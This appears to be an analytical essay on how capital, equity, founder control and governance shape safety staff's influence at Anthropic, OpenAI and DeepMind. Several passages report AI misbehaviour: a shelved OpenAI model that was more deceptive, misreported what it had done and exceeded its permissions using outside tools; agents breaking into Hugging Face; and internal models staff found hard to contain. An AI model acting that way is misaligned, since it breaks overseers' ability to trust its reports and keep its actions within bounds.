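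It is less clear that Anthropic still depends on investors, because it has spent little of their money and had $131 billion on hand in October. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, 14 times that of a year earlier, and that operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used. In the third quarter, revenue reached $17.0 billion and Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million. Without a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

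Anthropic's contracts for computing power now commit it to growth more firmly than its investors do. It has promised to spend about $895 billion over roughly two decades, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Tully examined seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic could not cancel 70 percent of that spending. Its customers, however, can leave at any time (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

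Anthropic could still afford a short delay. If it paid the $895 billion in equal instalments over 20 years, it would owe about $45 billion a year. Its reserves after the listing were probably more than $200 billion, enough to cover over four years of payments without any revenue. The real schedule is surely less even, but delaying a new model by three months would not bankrupt the company. A slowdown of several years might, because Anthropic ordered the computing power on the assumption that sales would keep rising.

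### What investors want, and what they can enforce

Investors who paid $83 a share presumably want Anthropic to grow, but they have little formal power to make it do so, since the co-founders hold a majority of votes on most questions. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. Its directors can therefore give up some profit for safety without breaching their duty to shareholders, but this gives employees no power to make them do it.

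But shareholders can sell their shares, and the share price affects how cheaply Anthropic can raise money and how rich its staff are. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17 on the first day and $88.30 on the second. Estimates of the company's value at the first close ranged from $1.27 trillion to $1.75 trillion, apparently because some included shares that Anthropic had promised to employees and lenders but not yet issued.

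Anthropic's talk of caution does not seem to have deterred investors. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that in June, days after filing confidentially to go public, the company suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development. Five months later, investors paid a record sum for its shares. But Anthropic had proposed a slowdown only if its rivals agreed and someone could enforce it, so investors had little reason to expect an early loss. Mowshowitz thought the share filing played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety. If so, whoever drafted it apparently believed that investors would dislike a company ready to make large ones.

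### When growth conflicts with caution

Growth and caution often go together. A bank will not give an AI system access to its accounts if the system makes things up or ignores instructions, so work that makes models more reliable also makes them easier to sell. Axios attributed Anthropic's lead over its rivals largely to its early focus on business customers, who care about reliability more than most customers do.

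The conflict begins when the danger falls mainly on people who are not customers, or when waiting lets a rival release first. It may be sharpest over AI systems that improve AI systems. As Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing, the company made building such systems the core of its business plan and warned that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so. Many safety staff think building them is the most dangerous thing the company could do.

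*The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's safety policy, offers the most direct evidence that financial interests prevail in such conflicts. Anthropic once promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models. It dropped that promise on 24 February 2026, in the month it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion. SaferAI, an organisation that grades how companies manage risk, had already cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024, because the company had replaced measurable limits with vaguer ones, and to 1.7 a year later. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* emphasised that Anthropic's valuation was higher each time it loosened the policy.

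That pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Anthropic's valuation rose throughout the period, so any policy change, stricter or looser, would have followed a rise in valuation. Competition from other companies could explain the loosening just as well, and Anthropic would have faced that pressure even if a charity had owned it.

Growth makes caution more expensive, but Anthropic and OpenAI have both sometimes been cautious anyway. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, at considerable cost, in the same month that it dropped its promise to pause. OpenAI paused its own training after the Hugging Face breach, and was worth far more in November than in February.

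### A twelve-month forecast

Around the start of March 2026, a few days after the We Will Not Be Divided letter, a version of the capital argument began to circulate in which people who care about safety had roughly twelve months to change how the companies behave. After that, stock market listings and competition would make it impossible.

On this view, companies listened to safety-minded staff because they needed the people who built the models. As AI systems do more of the work, companies will need those people less and capital more. After a listing, managers must also satisfy hundreds of thousands of shareholders instead of a handful, and the share price will react within seconds to any sign of delay. Anything that relies on executives' goodwill, scarce talent or voluntary promises would last only a few quarters. The proposed remedy was to make safety profitable beforehand, for example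 by getting business customers to demand safety certificates and making unsafe systems impossible to insure.

Critics raised several objections at the time:

- The argument used "safety" for different things. Users had rejected chatbots that lectured them, but that says little about whether they would reject tests for dangerous abilities.
- Safety researchers had no leverage in the first place, so a listing could not take it away. Another participant called this badly wrong, since researchers have many ways to affect what a company does.
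- Companies may pay for safety research mainly to keep their best capability researchers happy. In that case it does not matter whether AI can replace safety researchers, and the funding will last until AI can replace the capability researchers too.

The last objection is the most damaging to the deadline. If safety staff's position depends on how scarce their colleagues are, a listing does not change it. The objection is also bleak for safety staff, because it implies that they depend on what other people want.

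The forecast was that both Anthropic and OpenAI would go public within six to 18 months. Anthropic did so in under nine months, but OpenAI has not yet, and the commentator Michael Parekh (2026) wrote in October that its listing was now expected in 2027. The twelve months covered by the central claim end around March 2027, so it is too early to say whether that claim was right. Anthropic's first results as a public company will be a better test than its first two weeks of trading.

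The forecast treated the February letter as probably the best that staff could do, because the issue was simple and the opponent obvious. This judgement already looks mistaken. Since then, OpenAI has dropped its support for the Illinois liability bill after employees complained, and 1,324 people have signed Pacing the Frontier, which concerned a much more abstract issue than autonomous weapons. Management gave up little in either case, so staff may have become better organised without winning concessions large enough to worry investors.

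Anthropic shows signs of internal strain too. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described tension between people who joined hoping to profit from a listing and effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers and often worry about AI. It also reported a bitter split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. We would expect both if the capital argument is right, though the split had other causes, including the promise that Anthropic dropped in February.

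### Computing power for safety research

Some of the money for safety research pays salaries, but much of it has to pay for computing power. To test whether a method for controlling a large model works, researchers must run the model many times and often train new versions of it. They compete for chips with colleagues who are training the next model and with customers who pay to use the current one.

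Success in business makes it harder for safety research to compete for computing. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in a little under 70 cents for each dollar it spent on computing infrastructure, according to Tully. By the second quarter of 2026 it took in about $2.08. If chips are scarce, a safety experiment that uses a dollar's worth of computing now costs the company roughly two dollars in sales, three times as much as before. This is an average across all computing, including chips that train models instead of serving customers. Chips do seem to be scarce. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on computing under short-term deals, which it said cost significantly more than its long contracts.

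In July 2023, OpenAI tried to settle the competition for computing power in advance by promising its new Superalignment team 20 percent of what the company had secured by then. The team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, was given four years to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves.

The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Suppose that was 100 units. The team would get 20 units, or five a year if it spread them evenly over four years. If OpenAI was using 500 units a year by the end of that time, it would have kept its promise even though the team's five units were only 1 percent of the total.

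Fortune reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's allocation never came close to 20 percent. Sutskever and Leike had both resigned earlier that month. Leike wrote that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products", and soon joined Anthropic. OpenAI broke up the team, and by August nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of very capable AI had left.

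This is the best single example for the capital argument. Executives had made a public promise and a co-founder led the team it was meant for, yet OpenAI still put commercial work first. But money was probably not the only reason. Sutskever had helped dismiss Altman in November 2023, which very likely lost the team some goodwill. The promise also gave no one outside the team a way to check whether OpenAI was keeping it. Even with the same investors, OpenAI might have kept its promise better if it had published a formula and appointed an auditor.

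Outsiders still can't see what share of computing power goes to safety research, but the share may matter less than it did because the totals are now so large. Even 1 percent of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 would be $89 million. A safety team could therefore have far more chips than the Superalignment team ever did and still be falling behind the colleagues whose models it has to test.

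A second source of money is growing outside the companies' budgets. Anthropic's co-founders plan to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, and the company is putting 5 percent of its shares into a new public-benefit fund. With employees' pledges and the company's matching gifts, charitable giving could total $156 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

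Only some of this money will go to AI safety, but even a small share would be a lot for a field that size. It could fund researchers who are independent of AI companies, though it can't buy them access to unreleased models. Some people in the safety movement also fear that donors who got rich at Anthropic will favour technical research that assumes superintelligence can be made safe, and neglect campaigns to stop companies from building it.

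### What shares do to the people who own them

Employees' wealth is the hardest part of the capital argument to assess because it gives them a reason to keep quiet but also makes it easier for them to speak out.

Before Anthropic's listing, its employees held about 1.8 billion options to buy shares at an average price of $2.91, plus 1.1 billion other share awards. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reported that these were worth close to a quarter of a trillion dollars at the offer price. That averages more than $40 million per employee, but early employees hold much of it. Cameron cited an estimate that up to 2,800 people had more than $10 million and about 600 had more than $100 million. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, put the number above $100 million at 400 or more. Anthropic has about 5,300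 employees, and 2,800 is roughly half of them, so the typical employee probably has around $10 million.

If a three-month delay to a new model cut the share price by 5 percent, the staff as a whole would lose about $12 billion on paper. The typical employee would lose $500,000, more than all but a few workers have ever stood to lose from their employer's caution.

Shares can also tie employees to the company itself, but this depends on whether the shares have vested and can be sold. Even vested shares may be subject to a lock-up agreement, which prevents employees from selling them for a time after the company goes public.

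| Stage | What an employee loses by leaving | Stake in the share price |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet vested | The shares | Full |
| Vested but locked up | Nothing | Full, and the employee can't reduce it |
| Free to sell, but kept | Nothing | Full, by choice |
| Sold | Nothing | None |

Vesting gives a company leverage over its employees, but this leverage has weakened at frontier AI companies. Curi listed favourable vesting schedules among the perks that leading researchers get. Jacob Coxon lost his Anthropic shares by resigning, but if he had waited eight more weeks, he could have kept some of them and still made the same accusations.

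The lock-up gives people a stake in the share price but no reason to stay in the job. Anthropic considered longer lock-ups than usual while also planning to let existing shareholders sell in the offering itself, according to The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*. The co-founders took out nearly $2 billion. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) set out the terms for everyone else:

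| Date | Shares released | Whose |
|---|---|---|
| First day of trading | Up to 315 million | Current and former employees, consultants, officers, and directors who are not founders |
| 15 December | Up to 303 million | Employees and other holders |
| 5 January | 303 million | Employees and other holders |
| 19 January | 353 million | Employees and other holders |
| 2 February | 353 million | Employees and other holders |
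| After the full-year results | 1.7 billion | Employees and other holders |
| The following months | The rest, in stages after each set of results | Employees and other holders |

The 315 million shares were worth about $26 billion at the offer price, so many employees could have become financially independent on the first day. Nobody outside the company knows how many of them sold shares. Most of their wealth is still in locked-up shares, which they will be able to sell during 2027. This complicates the twelve-month forecast. The listing was supposed to end staff influence, but it will also make thousands of employees rich enough to resign over a disagreement, starting at about the time the forecast period ends.

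Evidence that shares keep people quiet comes mainly from OpenAI. Its exit agreements threatened the vested shares of anyone who broke them, and for years almost nobody did. In November 2023, a planned share sale gave employees a strong financial reason to want Altman back. Neither case involved ordinary shares in a listed company, which an employer can't easily take back or stop people from selling.

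In September 2026, about ten weeks before Anthropic's listing, Evan Hubinger and several colleagues at the company publicly endorsed Coxon's concerns, even though a fall in its reputation could have cost them a great deal. This is evidence that owning shares does not silence employees. Hubinger and his colleagues may have known that Amodei would take it well, but employees who were thinking mainly about the offer price would have kept their opinions to themselves until December.

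It is harder to show that employees speak out or leave because a share sale has made them rich. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. OpenAI had allowed them to sell over $10 billion, so many kept shares they could have sold. The following year, OpenAI's staff were unusually outspoken, and some gave their own money to political causes. But nobody has published a list of who sold, and a year of security breaches and political fights would have made staff more outspoken anyway.

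Many Anthropic employees intend to buy family homes, help relatives and give to charity, according to early New York Times reporting relayed by Kanchwala (2026) in *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth*. On the day of the listing, Palazzolo raised the possibility of mass departures in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, but two weeks later it is too early to tell whether they will happen.

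Employees who pledge their shares to charity still have a conflict of interest. Whether the charity fights malaria or studies AI safety, they have an unselfish reason to want the share price to stay high until the charity sells. That reason may be more persuasive than greed, because a conscientious person can feel that a successful release will save lives.

If wealthy employees leave, safety could suffer because of who remains. The people with the most vested shares joined early, often because they worried about AI. Newer recruits have more to lose by leaving and may have joined for different reasons. Anthropic seems aware of this risk. *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reported that the company has asked job candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. Candidates who want the money can guess the right answer, so the question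 probably screens out few of them.

### Whether investors need researchers to stay

The best reply to the capital argument is that cautious staff need not lose just because investors want growth. Growth depends on researchers, and some of the best researchers care about safety, so investors have a financial reason to keep them content. The OpenAI investor made this point when telling Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety to retain top talent. One anonymous remark is weak evidence, and anyone who owns part of OpenAI benefits if people think it is responsible. But investors acted on similar reasoning in 2023, when they helped reverse a decision that was about to drive out most of the company's staff.

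The reply works only if researchers would leave over safety specifically. Investors can satisfy most of the other wishes researchers described to Axios, such as more computing power, by spending more, and they would gladly do so because it also speeds up the next model. The reply also applies only indirectly to safety staff. If capability researchers would be ashamed to work at a company without a safety team, investors have a reason to fund one, but the team wouldn't necessarily need much power to be respectable.

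A researcher who leaves over safety also needs a more careful employer to move to. Leike could move from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 because Anthropic looked clearly more careful. Coxon, who had worked at both, thought neither was acting responsibly and left the industry. If more researchers come to agree with him, moving to a rival will no longer address their concerns, and the only serious threat they can make will be to stop working on frontier AI altogether.

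Few people could previously afford to threaten to quit, but many of Anthropic's staff will be able to once the lock-ups on their shares end. Those who would have retired anyway don't make the threat any stronger.

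## Founder control and the formal right to decide

Company law gives employees very little power over their employer. Shareholders elect the directors, the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the company. At Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, special arrangements for choosing directors keep outside investors from taking control. Only Anthropic has also given its staff votes as employees, on a few limited matters.

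### Who can overrule whom

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Separate body that can stop a release | Votes for staff as employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of seven, and the co-founders choose three | Not clear from the prospectus | Yes, on a few matters |
| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | None |
| Google | Shareholders, but two founders have just over half of the votes | None | None |
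| Meta | Shareholders, but Mark Zuckerberg has about 60 percent of the votes | None | None |

Zuckerberg's majority comes from shares with extra votes. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* put that majority at about 60 percent. Larry Page and Sergey Brin control Alphabet the same way. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to Alphabet's chief executive, who answers to a board that Page and Brin can replace.

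Investors have come to accept founder control. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, cited figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares. Since 1980, technology companies with several classes have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years.

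OpenAI has no controlling founder. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the OpenAI Foundation owns 26 percent of the business but can appoint and remove all of its directors. Under an agreement with California's attorney general, the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can also halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. No other body at the four companies has such a clear formal power to block a release.

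Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business. Ellen Aprill, a professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that it was hard for them "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". OpenAI has made two exceptions. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the business's board meetings without a vote. He probably has more formal power over OpenAI now than he had as an employee.

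### Anthropic's two special shares

Two shares determine who controls Anthropic, and neither carries any right to profits. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one and uses it to elect a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds the other, which carries 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the remaining directors. Anthropic called the structure "novel" in its filing.

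The founders' share keeps 50.1 percent of the general vote however many new shares Anthropic issues. The co-founders can therefore give away nearly all of their ordinary shares, about 240 million each, and still control that vote. They decide by majority how the founders' share votes, so four of them are enough. If no majority agrees, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the ordinary shareholders' votes, so public shareholders decide the outcome.

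The founders' control ends once their company has had fewer than three of the seven in it for 90 days. Until then, fewer people are needed to use the share as founders leave, and if only three remain, two can outvote everyone else. *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026) points out that the founders' control could end in five years or in 30. Ordinary shareholders would then elect three directors, and the trust would still elect four.

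The seven founders who will control Anthropic are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Christopher Olah, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish, Jack Clark and Tom Brown. Ben Mann is not among them, although Anthropic told The Next Web that it was still fair to call him a co-founder (Dina, 2026, *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*). Even an early and senior insider can therefore lack a share of formal control over the company.

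The trust is meant to be independent of all of them. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic, serve one-year terms that the trust can renew, and choose their successors by majority vote. The trust fills four board seats, but one of those appointments needs an additional approval. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the number of directors the trust elected was to rise gradually.

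Four of the five trustee seats are filled. The trustees are Neil Shah, who runs a global health organisation; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz thought they looked like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Trustees with that background have to learn about the dangers of a new model from someone else, which gives safety staff who can reach them a chance to influence their decisions.

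The trustees may have little to do with any particular model, however. The filing denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026) explained. They can choose directors and give advice. If they thought a release reckless, they would have to persuade their directors to stop it, or replace those directors with people who would.

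The employees' Class E shares would act as tie-breakers on some corporate issues, according to the Reuters story *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (Business Standard, 2026). If the founders can overrule the trust only with the employees' help, as Mowshowitz's reading suggests, employees have a veto over any attempt to do so. None of the other three companies offers its staff anything similar. But the veto doesn't cover training or releasing a model, because neither requires a shareholder vote.

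| Who disagrees at Anthropic | Who wins on paper | What staff can add |
|---|---|---|
| Outside shareholders and the founders | The founders | Almost nothing |
| The founders and the trust | The trust's directors have a board majority, but founders and employees can overrule the trust | Possibly the deciding votes |
| The founders among themselves | Ordinary shareholders, if no majority of founders agrees | The votes of any ordinary shares they own |
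| Safety staff and executives | The executives, unless the board intervenes | Evidence, argument and the threat to leave |

The old charter also protected the trust by making its powers hard to change. According to *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, a change needed a large shareholder vote and the consent of at least 75 percent of the board. With five directors, that meant four, so any two could block a change. But the trust also had a separate agreement, which Anthropic had not published and which, according to the analysis, might contain easier ways around these requirements.

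### Whether founder control protects staff

Founder control benefits staff who want caution because outside shareholders cannot dismiss Dario Amodei for delaying a model. In a letter published with the prospectus, the founders said Anthropic would keep the option of moving more slowly for safety, even if that weakened its competitive position. Vonk reported that their example was a model they had at first held back from wide release because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks.

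Staff who want a delay must therefore persuade four people, several of them researchers, which is surely easier than persuading stock market investors. Olah helped create the field that studies what happens inside neural networks, and is more likely than a pension fund manager to follow an argument about a strange test result. But if the staff can't persuade the four, they can appeal only to the trust.

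Founder control also lets founders do what they already want, whether that means limiting their company's work or expanding it. Page and Brin had a majority of Alphabet's votes both in 2018, when Google gave up Project Maven, and in 2025, when Alphabet dropped its pledge on weapons. Anthropic's leaders refused the Pentagon's terms but also ended the company's promise to pause. Zuckerberg has used his freedom from shareholders to spend enormous sums on catching up with rivals.

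Founders also cannot use their votes to cancel a contract. Amazon owns 14.6 percent of Anthropic and Google owns 13.4 percent, but their shares carry no general votes. Google is also a supplier, however, and Zinner noted that suppliers' contracts set out when Anthropic may draw financing and what happens if it fails to pay rent. About $70.7 billion of Anthropic's commitments falls due in the 12 months after 30 September, well above the yearly average if the total were spread over 20 years. There is no evidence that a supplier has used its contract to press Anthropic on safety, but the founders have to find the money to meet these commitments regardless of who elects the board.

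Founder control thus makes staff safer from investors but more dependent on a few individuals. Whether staff are better off depends on how far those individuals share their concerns, and for how long. An employee who joined in 2026 had little chance to judge this, and the founders' most specific promise had just ceased to apply.

### DeepMind's terms of sale

DeepMind's founders tried to solve this problem by contract. When Google bought the company in 2014, for a reported £400 million, it agreed to keep DeepMind's technology out of military use and to set up an ethics board. In 2019, The Economist's magazine *1843* described a further contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which would put any artificial general intelligence DeepMind built under the ethics board's control.

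DeepMind's founders could ask for an ethics board and a condition on military use because Google badly wanted the company and Facebook was interested too. They lost most of that bargaining power once they sold. The ethics board met once. Its greatest power concerned a system that did not yet exist, so Google could neglect the board for years without obviously breaching the agreement. The condition on military use didn't bind the rest of Google, which was working on Project Maven within four years of the sale.

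DeepMind's leaders then spent years seeking more independence, including a legal structure similar to a non-profit's. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had failed, and that managers had told staff in April that the talks were over. By then DeepMind relied heavily on its owner, Alphabet. It had lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet had written off £1.1 billion that DeepMind owed it.

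The founders could still have resigned, and Google would have hated to lose them. But they had sold the company to pay for computing power, staff and research, and leaving would have meant giving up all three. They had more formal protection than any group of employees has obtained since, but it gave them little say once Google was both the other party to the contract and the source of their budget.

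### OpenAI's restructuring

For years OpenAI could tell recruits that a non-profit with a duty to humanity controlled the business. In December 2024 it proposed to end that control. The non-profit would receive shares in the business and become mainly a grant-making charity.

In April 2025, twelve former employees, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Rosie Campbell, asked to file a brief opposing the plan in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. They argued that the non-profit's control was essential to the mission and that OpenAI had relied on it when recruiting. Other former employees joined academics and campaigners in writing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal powers over the non-profit.

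On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the non-profit would keep control after all. It credited conversations with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. It completed the restructuring that October, on terms that included the safety committee's power to halt releases. The new structure also removed the cap on investors' returns, as investors had wanted.

The former employees deserve some of the credit for the reversal. They could describe from experience what OpenAI had told its staff, which no outside lawyer could do. But they could only argue against the plan, while the attorneys general could have blocked it or delayed it for a long time. Musk's lawsuit also threatened the plan. Without the brief, the attorneys general would probably still have demanded concessions, though perhaps weaker ones.

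All 12 had left OpenAI, so their influence came from having worked there. They helped to save the non-profit board's legal power over the business, which the staff revolt of November 2023 had already overcome once. The new agreement makes that power clearer and gives a state official a reason to watch how the directors use it, but it can't ensure that employees would obey a board that dismissed a popular chief executive.

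### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was an attempt to bind the company in advance. Anthropic would pause if a model's abilities crossed a written threshold before the company's safety measures were good enough. This gave the people who tested models unusual authority, because their results could oblige the company to act even if executives preferred not to.

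The version of 24 February 2026 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moves the most demanding measures into the recommendations. Kaplan told Time magazine that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that tests had proved too imprecise to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, and that governments had done less than it had hoped. It replaced the old promise with regular risk reports and a public list of safety goals.

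Chris Painter of METR, who had read a draft, worried that without clear thresholds, danger could increase in small steps, with no single moment at which anyone had to raise the alarm. Other critics objected that Anthropic had already known about its competitors in 2023. A promise to pause would matter only when pausing would hurt the company, and Anthropic withdrew the promise as that situation approached.

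Anthropic's reasoning has some merit. If one careful developer stops and three careless ones continue, the world may be no safer. Keeping a promise that executives don't intend to honour is also risky, because they would be tempted to interpret every worrying test result generously. But that argument supports replacing a bad rule with a better one that still binds, whereas Anthropic kept for itself the judgement about when to slow down.

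Before February, a tester who disagreed with Anthropic's leadership could point to a rule, but now they have to win the argument. This was not simply a case of founders overruling researchers, since Kaplan is both and some of Anthropic's safety staff favoured the new policy. According to Zinner, the trust's right to elect four directors also dates from February, and Anthropic still dropped the promise.

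### How test results reach the decision

At OpenAI, staff test a model and pass their findings to an internal Safety Advisory Group, which assesses the risks and recommends safeguards. Under the company's Preparedness Framework, Altman or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The Safety and Security Committee oversees this process and can intervene.

Anthropic's process is harder to describe from its public documents. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit requirement to leave such decisions to the board. Under the scaling policy in force before February, testers reported on a model's abilities and safeguards, and the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" made the decision. Kaplan was the responsible scaling officer, so both decision-makers were among the company's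 seven co-founders. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review models before release.

Under all these arrangements, executives have formal authority but rely on staff for the facts. Staff therefore have real authority over a release as long as executives trust what they report. A chief executive cannot personally check whether a model lies about its work in one task out of 50. The members of a safety committee, who have other jobs and few staff, depend on testers even more.

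A warning can weaken each time someone summarizes it for a more senior person. Suppose a tester's result passes through a team leader, an advisory group and a senior executive before it reaches the decision-maker, and each has an 80 percent chance of passing on the essential point. The chance that the point reaches the decision-maker is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. A tester who can write directly to the decision-maker avoids all three steps. Such access may be more useful to safety staff than a vote, and the company gives up very little by allowing it.

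### The model OpenAI shelved

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October 2026. The model was better than OpenAI's earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had abandoned the release because of concerns researchers raised during internal testing. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, called this rare for a major developer.

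Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was more deceptive and did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It also exceeded its permission, continuing tasks without asking and sometimes using outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the same day that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company said it would instead work on making later models safe, and expected those to be even more capable.

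This is the best public evidence that safety staff can stop a release. The launch was only days or weeks away, and OpenAI would almost certainly have gone ahead if not for the test results. The safety team succeeded because executives believed its findings. It could hardly have forced the decision by threatening to leave, since its departure would have hurt the company too little.

Holding the model back was unusually easy to justify commercially, though. A model that misreports its work and ignores the limits of a task is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and business customers would have noticed. OpenAI had spent the summer explaining why its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and another such incident could have been ruinous. It also had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, which went on sale in mid-November, about six weeks after the earlier model's planned debut. OpenAI gave up some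 revenue and prestige but kept its competitive position.

A harder test of safety staff's influence would be stopping a model that customers would love, that was dangerous mainly to other people, and that had no successor expected soon. Nobody outside the companies knows of a case in which safety staff stopped such a model.

The timing also shows how limited the approved route for raising safety findings is. Three days after the report on GPT-6.1 Astra, the Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni. Whatever the truth about those dismissals, OpenAI acted on safety findings raised through its own process around the same time that it punished people it accused of sharing too much outside that process.

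### Models that may never be released

By late November, the argument had widened from one faulty model to a whole generation of models. On November 24, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The report drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said the models were far more powerful than anything on sale, and that staff had found them hard to contain or control even in tests.

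Employees were considering three courses, which Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models Can*, summarised:

- use future frontier models only inside the company;
- sell narrower products and restrict who outside can use them;
- stop training more powerful models.

*OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (The New Voice of Ukraine, 2026) reports that some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others accused management of caring more about winning the race than about safety. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company does not make the model safe.

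Two dozen sources are a lot for a news story, but the two companies employ well over 10,000 people. The phrase "many employees" reflected the sources' impression, and worried people have more reason than others to speak to a reporter. Still, both companies responded as if the debate was real, and neither said its strongest models were under control.

Anthropic's reply points to a weakness in staff influence. Safety staff have the most authority when a model is released, because companies have built their tests and committees around release. If a company never releases its best model, nobody has to sign off that it is ready, even though it can still escape, deceive the people using it or help build its successor. Withholding the model would look cautious, but could leave the testers with less real authority than before.

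The three courses also differ greatly in how much a company would lose. A company that sells narrower products keeps some of its revenue. One that uses a model only internally loses sales but can still do faster research. A company that stops training gives up its main advantage over its rivals, and at Anthropic four founders would have to want that, or directors chosen by the trust would have to insist. Staff would probably win the restrictions long before they won a halt. By early December neither company had announced a halt, and it is too soon to say what the debate has changed.

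### A board seat or a right to refuse

The early-2025 Brookings commentary proposed that employees seek a seat on the board, but a single vote would rarely decide anything. If staff elected one of seven directors, that director's vote would decide the outcome only when the other six split three to three. If those six voted independently and each was equally likely to vote either way, this would happen 31 percent of the time. If each instead had a 90 percent chance of siding with management, it would happen about 1.5 percent of the time.

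A staff director would also see board papers and could ask the chief executive about a test result in front of the other directors, which may matter more than the vote. But the director would owe duties to the company and could not simply report back to colleagues or follow their instructions.

Germany has long had worker representatives on company boards. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers elect half of the supervisory board, which appoints the executives, but the chair, who normally comes from the shareholders' side, can break a tie. The economists Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied smaller companies, where workers hold a third of the seats, by comparing firms founded just before and just after a 1994 change in the law. They found no sign that worker directors raised wages and some evidence that they increased investment. These findings are evidence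 against both the fear that worker directors would ruin a company and the hope that they would transform it. They are weaker evidence of how such directors would vote on a dangerous AI model, because wages and investment are not questions of public safety.

A right to refuse work, which DeepMind's organisers want, has a different weakness, because the work can continue if others are willing to do it. In 2018 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that employees who objected to military work could ask to move to other work. When staff protested the next year against supplying headsets to the US Army, Microsoft kept the contract. British law lets doctors and nurses refuse to take part in abortions except in emergencies, and hospitals still provide them because enough colleagues are willing.

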